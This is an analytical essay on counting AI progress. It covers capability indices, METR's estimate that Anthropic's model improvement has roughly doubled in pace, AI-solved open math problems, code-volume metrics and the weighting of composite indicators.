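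They then argue that getting from a score to capability takes two inferences, first from the score to the skill the test sampled, and then from that skill to capability in general. Typing speed has a true zero and even units, yet a secretary who types twice as fast is not twice as good a secretary. Defenders of the measures reply that very different tests give similar results. The ECI and METR's time horizons have a correlation of about 0.85, which is good evidence that they share a common factor. But this agreement supports the ranking much more than the distances between models, because two scales can put models in the same order and still space them differently.

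The even spacing of an index's points comes from its formula. In the ECI, a step from 27% to 50% on any benchmark equals a step from 50% to 73% because Epoch AI chose the function σ. Other functions might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The practical effect seems small, as the sceptics concede, because changing the function would shift the distances between neighbouring models but leave the overall shape of the chart much the same. But they also point out that the index has a correlation of 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so the data give little support to any particular spacing.

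Their strongest premise is that test designers write new benchmarks around what the newest models can nearly do, in order to separate those models from one another. Benchmarks published since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If ability rose steadily while the tests became more sensitive to small differences, a chart could show acceleration that had not happened. The α in the formula is meant to correct for this, but it works only to the extent that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

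Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four capability metrics and comparing how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Sceptics reply that the three metrics (the ECI, its mathematics subset and the time horizon) may share a fault, because all of them include newer reasoning tests, which reasoning models are especially good at. The fourth metric, WeirdML, is a single older-style benchmark that separates models less sharply, and it showed no acceleration. One exception is weak evidence for the sceptics, but it means that the three positive results count for less than three independent ones.

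The sceptics show that taking time horizons literally leads to absurd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. This objection holds for a linear axis but not for a logarithmic one, on which the update was worth 1.3 doublings. However, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in step with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, at about 6 percentage points per doubling. Taking logarithms therefore gives something close to an ordinary benchmark score, with the same problems.

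A model that completes eight-hour test tasks half the time cannot do a day's work, because real jobs are less tidy than test tasks. This weakens even the narrower case for minutes as a measure of usefulness, which rests on employers paying for work by the hour.

The conclusion goes slightly too far, because some statements about speed need only a ranking. If one laboratory reaches a certain level in January and its rival reaches it in August, the rival is seven months behind however anyone stretches the scale. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was within 5 Arena points of the best American model, a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, so a Chinese laboratory had come close to matching the American leader in about five weeks. Such delays are measured in units of time, which everyone agrees on, and are enough to answer many of the questions people ask about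 national leads.

Acceleration is harder to establish, since it requires comparing gains at two different levels of the scale. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The yearly gain in points has doubled, but if each point above 110 represents half as much capability as each point below it, capability grew by the same amount in both years.

### Twice as fast

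A company's safety commitments can depend on this kind of comparison. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to advance twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research.

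METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

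The published evidence is mostly the AECI, and the multiple depends on which models and methods go into it.

| What the estimate includes | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models without the most recent internal ones | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, including internal ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
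| Anthropic's models, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The difference between the first two rows comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that the results for public models alone could still be explained by one exceptional model, with no change of pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

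The threshold concerns overall capability, while METR's finding of a 1.9-times pace on the AECI covers tasks with clear answers, on which models have always done best. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, omitted that qualification in its summary and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The baselines also differ. If Anthropic's pace before October 2025 averaged 10 points a year, but its fastest sustained pace was 12, a current pace of 19 points is 1.9 times the average and only 1.6 times the fastest. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the true baseline was lower and the multiple should be higher. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

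Anthropic's earlier risk reports relied partly on a different unit, how much faster its staff work. Staff can become much faster without the models improving at the same rate, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic had argued that doubling overall progress would require a staff speed-up of about 40 times, ten times the fourfold speed-up it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the figure at around 5 times. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start, and perhaps 10 times by now, since each new improvement takes more work to find than the last.

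The lower estimates assume that software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, so a company needs 2.5² = 6.25 times as much labour to make progress 2.5 times as fast with the same computing power. A company that reports a fourfold speed-up is therefore close to the threshold on Redwood Research's assumptions but far from it on Anthropic's.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey behind it had too small a sample and that its questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that the report's evidence did not establish this.

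Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The private report's central estimate was just below 2 and more likely to be too high than too low, but it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of that report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the data are too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2. METR later gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

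Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential details that might help rival developers move faster, which is plausible. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

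Anthropic had incentives to report both faster and slower progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors reward fast progress. But crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny and possibly extra work, which gives a company a reason to stay just below it. The August wording fits this second incentive. However, Anthropic also opened its records to METR and allowed it to publish an estimate at about the level of the threshold, which is evidence against a simple account of under-counting. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The threshold allows either basis, so the announcement took effect without Anthropic accepting that its measured pace had reached 2.

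### Points and the five tests

Splitting an improvement into smaller steps distorts scores and indices much less than it distorts counts of records and releases, because the total gain stays the same. However, scores and indices depend more on the judgement of whoever builds the scale.

| Test | Benchmark score | Capability index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | Low if the answers have leaked or the developer chooses the setup | Higher, since one benchmark moves the index only a little | Higher, since METR runs the tests, though practice on similar tasks can pay |
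| Splitting | Ten small releases gain no more than one large one, but near-duplicate tasks exaggerate a gain | The same, with near-duplicate benchmarks | Ten small releases gain no more than one large one |
| Number of attempts | The best of many runs beats a typical run | Luck on separate benchmarks partly cancels out | Luck matters most at the top, where tasks are few |
| Who admits | The benchmark's designer, and often the developer that runs it | Epoch AI for the ECI, Anthropic for the AECI | METR, which chooses the tasks and times the people |
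| Repeating the count | Possible where the questions are public | Possible for public models, but not for a company's internal ones | METR publishes data, but a new set of tasks can change old figures |

Anthropic could make its index easier to check without revealing anything about its research methods. If it published the AECI score of every model it has released, along with the benchmarks behind each score, outsiders could compare the trend with Epoch AI's index for the same models and see how much of the acceleration depends on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. They would then have to trust Anthropic only about the contribution of its internal models.

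## Counting solved problems and finished work

Some counting units exist outside any benchmark. An open problem is a precise question, usually in mathematics, that nobody has answered. It counts as solved when someone settles it with a proof or disproof. A software release counts when developers publish a packaged, numbered version of a program, and a paid task counts when a client accepts the work.

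### The hundred most-discussed open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. In 2014 and 2020, the research project AI Impacts collected data on when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) uses these data to estimate that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, an average of about 0.35 problems on a list of 100 would be solved in six months, so 32 is roughly 90 times the normal pace. AI Impacts warns that its data probably contain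 several biases, but no reasonable disagreement over which problems belong on the list could produce a jump that large.

Ranking problems by mentions keeps AI companies from choosing them. But it measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, gets many mentions because other theorems assume it. The ranking could also favour solved problems, because a solution leads to many new papers. To avoid this, the count has to stop before the solutions appear.

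Extending the list to the top 300 adds less famous problems, but the extra cases make it easier to judge what kind of result AI produces. In the top 300, counterexamples (single objects that break a general rule) made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that some people were wrong to suspect that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can often find by searching.

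### One release, five totals

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of AI-written mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives enough figures to count the batch in several ways.

| What adds one | Total |
|---|---|
| A paper | 722 |
| An open problem that the papers address | 372 |
| A problem solved in full | About 234 |
| A problem with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step | About 156 |
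| A problem on one list of the top 500 | 90 |

Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372, or 21%, close to djbinder's figure of one-fifth. The two samples probably overlap, so the match is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the model solved roughly 6% of them in full, or one in 17. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which shows how much a rate can depend on which problems are included.

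The 372 are not independent either. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other results from the same batch. Another paper, from October, proved a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis places certain zeros of a function on the centre line of a strip, and the paper ruled them out of the outer quarter. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the hypothesis. A tally of results counts both proofs, but a tally of famous problems counts only the proof of the hypothesis.

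ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that language models produce by comparing problems in pairs, gives a substantial subproblem its own place if it matters independently. This rule affects much of the list, since 243 of the 500 problems in the October edition carry the label "subcases solved".

### Running tallies of Erdős problems

A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Anyone can try an AI model on them and announce a success. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 of the problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that had already been published. Each of these raised the tally as much as a new solution would have.

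The mathematician Terence Tao, who tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems on a public wiki, has warned against reading much into such totals. He says the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. AI has also disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers. A running tally counts that result the same as a solution to one of the easier problems.

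In a 2026 lecture, Tao raised four further objections to announced successes:

- People announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
- They often leave out how many attempts they made and what those cost.
- Outsiders cannot tell how much human experts helped.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to meet these objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose the 65 problems he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. These became 68 formal conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models resolved none.

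Adamczewski and Bloom then kept trying with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings.

| | One attempt each, $300 limit | All attempts together |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures resolved | 2 | 5 |
| Computing cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per conjecture resolved | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

A company announcing its successes could truthfully have claimed five. One of them was a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. The model had disproved it during the first run, at a cost of $405, but the testers had calculated the spending at an older model's lower prices. When they corrected the mistake, they removed the result because it had exceeded the spending limit.

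Even this careful list can count one problem several times. One problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark includes a conjecture for each. Proving any of them disproves the other two, so one discovery could add three to the score. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that an earlier project's nine resolved statements came from only seven problems, of which four were clearly settled.

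Without a fixed list of problems, there are very many easy ones to count. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent, so a success rate of 1% would add 574 solutions to the count. The site also publishes failed attempts, which provides the denominator Tao found missing.

### Who solved it

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, means roughly that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs.

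When two companies' models prove the same open problem on the same day, the best way to count the result depends on the purpose. A tally of progress in mathematics should add one, because there is one fewer open problem. A comparison of the companies should give each full credit, because each has shown that its models can produce a proof. Splitting the credit, as fractional counting does with papers, would make both look half as capable. Giving all the credit to the first company would make the ranking depend on which one published slightly earlier that day.

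Counts of solved problems also depend on how much credit goes to people and earlier work. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions settled half of a famous prize problem about the forces inside atomic nuclei. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rested on. A tally could count this as zero, half or one solved problem, and could assign some of the credit to the earlier researchers.

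On its list of unsolved problems, Epoch AI calls a problem "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. *Open Problems* describes one solution that failed this test because an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. The Riemann hypothesis could be a hard case under this rule, because a mathematician worked with the models. Such a strict rule avoids exaggerating what AI did alone, but it would miss progress made by people and models working together.

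### From lines of code to releases

Each stage of software development has its own counting unit. Developers write lines of code, group related changes into commits, and open pull requests to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main program. Eventually the team publishes a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI coding tools. The figures below show the combined effect of all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

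| Unit | Activity after adopting AI, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI made developers 17 times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on the unit counted. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users may now be using AI privately. This comparison could count ordinary growth between the two years as an effect of AI, although tests on coding tools without AI somewhat reassured them.

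They explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and manage releases, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version of their model with one stage,

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate of how poorly one substitutes for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), while the equal weights are only for illustration. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

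A release is a better unit than a line of code, but its size can change too. On these figures, a typical release now contains about 13 times as many new lines as before. If those lines add useful features, the 30% is too low. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps increased overall, rising sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

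Flat usage does not prove that the new apps are bad. People have limited time for apps and may be slow to find good ones, and Demirer and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations from low quality. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

### An order to double

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

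Goodhart's law would predict that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, but He and colleagues found evidence against this. Only a small change followed the order itself, and most of the gain came after each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting should have made it smaller. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

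The size of changes is weaker evidence than it looks about whether developers split their work, because AI has also inflated line counts. If a change that once took 35 lines now takes 122, a developer can split it in two and each half will still have 61 lines, more than the original. The timing is better evidence, because developers who had not yet adopted AI faced the same target and so would have had the same reason to split their work.

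The bar for merging a pull request also changed between 2024 and 2026. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company reversed no more changes than before, so quality may have held up. He and colleagues say that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

### What share of code AI writes

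Suppose a project receives ten commits in one week. An AI agent makes four of them, each with 50 lines of 30 characters. A developer makes the other six, each with 25 lines of 40 characters, and accepts autocomplete suggestions for half of those characters.

| Unit | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Commits by the agent | 40% |
| Lines in the agent's commits | 57% |
| Characters that any AI tool wrote | 75% |
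| Commits with any help from AI | 100% |

All four figures describe the same week. Real commits vary in size similarly. In a sample of only 99 commits from the same projects, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a median of 52 added lines per commit for one AI agent and 28 for people.

Public claims often leave out the unit. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code there. Readers can't tell how far apart the two companies were without knowing whether each figure refers to lines, characters or something else.

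A count of AI-assisted commits also depends on whether the tools leave a signature. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits in September 2026 whose records credit an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 87% of them. Some of that lead could reflect how consistently each tool adds a signature, and the count misses code that developers paste in from a chatbot without crediting it.

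AI's share of the code is a poor guide to how much more code people produce. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (small self-contained blocks of code) and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The study also estimated that this use of AI increased code contributions by only 3.6%. If functions grew at the same rate, a group that used to write 100 functions now produces about 104, of which AI writes 30 and people 74. In that case, most of the AI's functions replaced ones that people would have written.

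### Tasks that staff hand over

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents finish the research tasks that its own staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These bands resemble METR's time horizons, except that METR fixes its tasks in advance and OpenAI's staff choose theirs as they go.

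Staff can raise or lower the success rate by changing which tasks they give the agents. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If staff assign equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 52%. If four fifths of the tasks are monitoring, it is 68%, with no change in the agents. Staff may also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect.

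Success rates also depend on how unclear results are treated. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the success rates excluded uncertain outcomes. If 35 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and 30 of the other 65 succeed, the published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. In the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once. The rate for October is stricter because it counts only unaided work.

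OpenAI's September report calls the volume of code easy to gather but hard to interpret. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still includes lines of code changed among its measures of output, alongside research experiments and a capability index.

Price is a natural weight for paid work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on freelance projects with known prices. Suppose such a benchmark has eight projects worth $50 each and two worth $2,000 each. An agent that completes four of the $50 projects has finished 40% of the projects but less than 5% of the work by value. Splitting a $200 job into two $100 jobs doesn't change the total value.

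However, prices have to stay fixed at what clients paid people. If agents become good at designing logos, the market price of a logo will fall, and a total calculated at current prices could drop even as the agents improve.

### Solved problems, finished work and the five tests

A proof checker makes solved problems very hard to fake, while releases and internal tasks depend much more on the people who report them.

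| Test | Famous problems on a fixed list | Software releases | Tasks that staff hand to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | Very high, since the proof has to be correct | Low, since a new version number may be enough | Low, since staff can hand over easy tasks |
| Splitting | Hard, unless the list includes closely related problems | One update can become several | Two halves count as two, unless price or hours weight them |
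| Number of attempts | More computing buys more solutions, and few companies publish their failures | Releases that nobody uses still count | Failures lower the rate, but unclear outcomes drop out |
| Who admits | The compiler of the list, then a proof checker or other experts | The developer | The company, through its own classifier |
| Repeating the count | Possible if the list and its date are public | Possible for public software | Impossible for outsiders |

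A fixed list of problems runs out, as a benchmark does. Of djbinder's 100 problems, 32 have been solved, and another year at the same pace would remove nearly all the rest. The remaining problems are probably harder than those already solved, so the count is likely to slow even if AI keeps improving at the same rate. Replacing solved problems with new ones would keep the count going, but the new ones would be less famous, so a solution in 2028 would not mean the same as one in 2026.

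## Combining counts, and who does the counting

Every counting unit has some weakness, so many publishers merge several counts into one score, called a composite indicator. A 2006 review cited more than 160 of them, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Each count needs a weight, and the weights can determine who ranks first.

### Two countries, two counts

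The United States leads China on notable AI models (50 to 30 in 2025), and China leads on AI patents (74.2% to 12.1% of 2024 grants). To combine these figures, a publisher has to put models and patents on one scale. Suppose the leader on each count gets 100 and the other country gets a proportional score. The United States then scores 100 for models and 16 for patents, and China scores 60 for models and 100 for patents.

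| Weight on models | Weight on patents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58 | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 67 | 76 |
| 70% | 30% | 75 | 72 |
| 80% | 20% | 83 | 68 |

The leading country changes when models get about 68% of the weight. The weights also determine how many patents count as much as one model. With equal weights, China would gain one point from one more notable model, while the United States would need about 1,900 more AI patents to gain a point. Whoever sets the weights therefore defines a new counting unit, the index point.

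The scale matters as much as the weights. A common method gives the lowest country on each count 0 and the highest 100. If the index covers only these two countries, the United States gets 100 for models and 0 for patents, China gets the reverse, and a 60% weight on models puts the United States ahead by 60 to 40. Adding a third country with no models and no patents produces the scores in the table, and the same weight then puts China ahead by 76 to 67.

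A publisher can also multiply scores instead of adding them, which lowers the result sharply if any one count is very low. With a 70% weight on models, the multiplied score is models^0.7 × patents^0.3. That gives China 70 and the United States 58, although adding put the United States first. The OECD found that the method also changed rankings in real data on the technology of 23 countries. With equal weights on every indicator, Korea came 5th when the scores were added, 16th when they were multiplied and 9th under a method that uses only the order of countries on each indicator.

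### What published weights reward

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford HAI's ranking of countries, which combines 42 indicators in eight groups. The ranking's scores for 2023 were 70.06 for the United States, 40.17 for China and 27.21 for the United Kingdom. Each indicator's share of the whole index is its weight within its group multiplied by the group's weight.

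| Ingredient | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| AI papers and their citations (four indicators) | 11.8% |
| AI degree programmes taught in English (two indicators) | 5.7% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |

A government can write a strategy document in a few months, and the indicator records only whether one exists. Having one can add up to 4.4 points to a country's score, while leading the world in notable models adds at most 3.7. For comparison, the United Kingdom, in third place, was 1.7 points ahead of India, in fourth. These weights are defensible for "vibrancy", which Fattorini and colleagues define as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. They would be strange for an index of capability, but headlines about the AI race may treat the index as one.

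Four senior members of the survey's team set the weights separately, and the tool uses the median. They thought education and responsible AI fairly important but gave both a low weight, because few countries had good data. The weights therefore reflect data availability as well as importance. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and says that using them to reward good data can favour whatever is easy to measure.

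The United States also came first on all three of the tool's narrower indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness and policy, so no weighting of those three could put another country ahead. Lower ranks are much less secure. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, but the tool's previous edition had placed India fourth in 2023, which would make the rise only one place. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues announced a "streamlined indicator set" in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), and that change probably explains the difference.

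Language models have composite scores too. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. One more solved problem in CritPt, a set of 40 hard physics problems, adds 0.25 points to the index, while one more right answer in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, adds 0.01.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in its Intelligence Index and gave 34% of the weight to agents, 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general ability. In October it returned to equal weights. On 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 had 61 points and GPT-5.5 had 60, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). After the June change, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 56 and 55. The order and the gap stayed the same, so the change didn't distort that comparison. But a chart that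 joined the May and June figures would show both models getting worse, although neither had changed.

A model's total score depends more on the weights when its abilities are uneven. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with a total of 26.0. Under the June weights, with knowledge work replacing the agents category, its total would be about 27.2. A rival that scored 26.5 in every category would beat it under equal weights but lose to it under the June weights.

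### The case for many indicators and a judge

Research evaluators have argued about relying on single numbers for longer than AI analysts have. In December 2012, a group of journal editors and publishers met in San Francisco to discuss the journal impact factor, the average number of citations per article in a journal. Librarians had used it to choose subscriptions, and universities had come to use it to judge scientists. The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) asks universities to stop using it this way and to judge research on its own merits, with the help of a range of measures. It also asks suppliers of metrics to publish their data and methods and to state what they consider manipulation.

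*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) sets out ten principles for using such numbers. Experts should make the decision, with numbers in support. Evaluators should set the rules before researchers finish the work, and let those researchers check the data. They should also use several indicators, because relying on one invites gaming. For example, Hicks and colleagues infer that paying for papers in Australia lowered their quality, although later work disputes this.

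The argument for using several indicators and a judge assumes that different units have different weaknesses, that inflating all the indicators is harder than inflating one, and that the judge will notice when the indicators disagree.

Different units often share a weakness. Counts of papers and patents both miss work that companies keep secret, so reading them together does not reveal it. In the 2024 Vibrancy Tool, CSET supplied the data for papers, citations and patents, which together made up 15% of the index, so one mistake in its records could have affected all three. Averaging indicators reduces such shared errors less than unrelated ones. If *k* indicators have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the average is √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*) times that of one indicator. Averaging nine indicators cuts the error to a third if their errors are uncorrelated,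 but only to 75% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more indicators could not bring it below 71%.

Whether several indicators cost more to inflate than one depends on how the publisher combines them. Suppose a company can raise its score on a test with leaked answers for $10,000 a point, and on a well-guarded test for $100,000 a point. Gaining five points on an index that uses only the guarded test costs $500,000. If the index is an equal average of both tests, the same gain costs $100,000, because the company can raise its leaked-test score by ten points and ignore the other test. If the index uses the lower score, and the company starts level on both tests, the gain costs $550,000, because the company must raise both scores. China's "high-value" patent category has the same fault as the average, since an applicant can qualify by meeting only the easiest condition.

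A company can also avoid the expensive indicators by advertising only the flattering ones. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, and weights each by how often a capability appears in that field's real tasks. That is a better basis for the weights than four people's opinions, and a bank has good reason to prefer the finance index. But separate indices also give every developer more chances to find one where it ranks first.

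Judges can notice that counts disagree only if they see the separate numbers, which a composite hides unless its publisher prints them too. Judges also need to know the field. CSET combined paper counts and benchmark results with specialists' knowledge for three AI topics (re-identification, speaker recognition and image synthesis). But specialists have interests of their own. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work, used to work or hope to work for a company that makes one. The numbers then serve as a check on the judges, and Hicks and colleagues likewise argue for using metrics to challenge bias in peer review.

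The argument therefore holds when the units come from separate sources, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another, and the judges declare their interests. A weighted average usually fails the second condition, even when its weights are published.

| Test | Composite index | Separate indicators and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | As low as the cheapest ingredient, relative to its weight | Higher, if the judge ignores an indicator that looks inflated |
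| Splitting | Similar indicators count the same thing twice | A judge can treat them as one |
| Number of attempts | Developers can choose among several indices | Developers can still choose what to advertise |
| Who admits | Whoever sets the weights | The judge, who may have interests |
| Repeating the count | Easy, if the data, weights and old versions are public | Hard, because two judges may disagree |

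### What the research reforms changed

More than 25,000 people and organisations have signed DORA. Signing takes almost no effort, so the total is weak evidence of what signatories do in practice. Of 981 Canadian signatories, seven were universities or colleges, according to University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment continues to gain traction*. *CoARA by numbers* (Pölönen and Rushforth, 2025), which tracked membership of a newer European reform coalition, found that institutions often sign more than one such initiative, so adding up the signatories of several would count some institutions more than once.

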